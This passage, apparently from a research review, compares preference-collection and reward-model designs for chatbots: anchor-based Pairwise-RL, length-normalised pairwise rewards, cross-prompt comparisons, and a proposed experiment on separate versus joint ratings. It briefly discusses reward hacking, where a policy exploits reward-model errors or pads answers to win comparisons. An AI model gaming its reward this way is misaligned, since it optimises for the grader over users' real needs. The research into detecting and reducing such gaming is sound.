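Xu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to less reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes less. The reward is a probability and can't exceed 1, so extending an already large lead over the anchor adds little. With the sigmoid, increasing a lead from 2 to 4 raises the reward only from 0.88 to 0.98. But a developer could get the same effect by scoring the answer and the anchor separately and applying the sigmoid to the difference. The experiment compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement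 came from letting the reward model see both answers.

The choice of anchor also mattered. The researchers generated multiple answers per prompt and used a conventional reward model to pick the anchor. In tests with a smaller chatbot, the overall score was 39.2 with a random answer as the anchor, 41.7 with the top-ranked of 30 answers, and 41.2 with the top-ranked of 50. They think the conventional reward model's top-ranked answers become less reliable as the sample grows.

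Pairwise-RL makes the reward model's task more like the annotator's but less like the user's, because the user never sees the anchor. If the reward model gives too much weight to small visible differences, the chatbot could learn to add one more example than the anchor has. The benchmarks measured skills such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, so they would not show whether the reward model had started giving such details more weight.

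*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons without an anchor to train role-playing chatbots. An AI judge compares pairs of the chatbot's own answers in both orders, and the system discards any pair for which the verdict changes. To discourage padding, the system multiplies each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by the winner's own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half the reward. This guards against one unwanted attribute that the developers already knew about, but it could also penalize an answer whose extra length was useful.

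### Comparing answers to different prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators to compare answers to different prompts and say which answered its own prompt better. In their term "joint preferences", "joint" refers to judging a prompt and its response together, not to joint evaluation.

They collected 2,000 comparisons from people and about 50,000 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, covering summaries of Reddit posts and general requests for help. Some comparisons paired two answers that had each won, or each lost, against another answer to its own prompt. Annotators had a clear preference in 71% of these cases. For example, an annotator preferred a losing answer that suggested a bath for a dog that kept scratching over a losing answer that refused to give a chili recipe. Same-prompt comparisons could only show that both answers had lost, not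 that one was much better than the other.

Comparisons across prompts help determine the constant for each prompt that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. When annotators compared a previous winner with a previous loser from another prompt, they preferred the loser 19% of the time and called the two equal 28% of the time. This can happen even if preferences don't depend on context, because a response that lost to an excellent one may still be better than a response that beat a terrible one. Bansal and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that preferences do depend on context.

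Cross-prompt comparisons also improved training. When Mistral-7B, a small language model, learned from both cross-prompt and same-prompt comparisons, its win rate against reference answers was 5.2 points higher on summaries and 3.3 points higher on requests for help than when it learned from same-prompt comparisons alone. Using both kinds doubled the number of comparisons, but the win rate on summaries was still 4.2 points higher when the researchers used equal amounts of data.

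The annotators' explanations give some indication of which qualities mattered, but the researchers did not estimate how much weight each one carried. The evaluability hypothesis suggests that cross-prompt comparisons could give some hard-to-judge qualities less weight than same-prompt comparisons do. For example, comparing an answer about taxes with one about chili doesn't help an annotator notice that the tax answer leaves out an exception, though it may help them judge general qualities, such as whether the answer is useful at all. The researchers also warn that some prompts, such as how to cook fried rice and how to steal a neighbor's wifi, are too different to compare sensibly.

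### An experiment that would detect the divergence

A direct test would measure how much each quality affects judgments in each mode. This requires responses in which the qualities vary independently, but repeated answers from one model are often too similar, and length tends to rise with depth. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) increases variation by instructing a model to write responses with particular properties, then removing those instructions before using another prompt to get a ranking. The same technique could produce short deep answers, long shallow ones, and confident and cautious versions of each. Experts would check that the versions differ as intended.

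Researchers would randomly assign judges to see either one response per prompt or two. Both groups would rate each response from 1 to 7, so they would differ only in whether they judged responses separately or jointly. Because judges will remember earlier responses, those in the separate group should rate only a few each and never see two answers to the same prompt.

Let $x_{ik}$ be the amount of quality $k$ in response $i$, and let $M$ be 0 for separate evaluation and 1 for joint. A simple model of the ratings is

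$$\text{rating}_i = a + bM + \sum_k (w_k + \delta_k M)\,x_{ik} + \text{noise}.$$

The weight of quality $k$ is $w_k$ in separate evaluation and $w_k + \delta_k$ in joint evaluation. In the invented example, $\delta_k$ would be 0 for clarity and 3 for depth. People who see two responses might spread their ratings further apart, which would increase every weight by the same proportion. Researchers should therefore also compare the ratios between weights, which such an increase would leave unchanged. In the example, depth counts for a fifth as much as clarity in separate evaluation and four fifths as much in joint evaluation.

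For the joint group, the model should include the qualities of the other response on the screen. If judges rate a response lower when the other one is more detailed, the size of the drop would show how much the other response affects their judgment. Random pairing would separate this effect from the weight that judges give to the response's own detail.

The experiment also needs repeated labels. A second group of judges who rate responses separately would show how often two groups disagree even when both use the same mode, a baseline missing from Bansal and colleagues' 2023 study. Asking some judges to repeat their ratings weeks later would show how consistent individuals are. The analysis should keep close pairs and pairs on which judges disagree.

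Such a test need not be large. Suppose ratings of similar responses have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and half the responses are deep and half shallow. About 560 ratings in each mode would then give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the modes in the effect of depth, at the 5% significance level. In practice the test would need somewhat more ratings, because those from the same judge are not independent.

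Two more groups could give verdicts instead of ratings. One would give a single response a thumbs up or down, and the other would choose between two responses. Comparing these groups with the rating groups would show the effect of changing the scale. With more labels, researchers could also train a reward model on each group's data and estimate each model's weights from its scores for the same responses.

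The same materials could test the remedies. If a rubric works by making depth easier to judge, judges who see one response and a rubric should give depth nearly as much weight as judges who see two responses. If separate assessments work as intended, a judge using PREPAIR should give less weight to a confident tone than a judge who compares the responses directly, and at least as much weight to depth.
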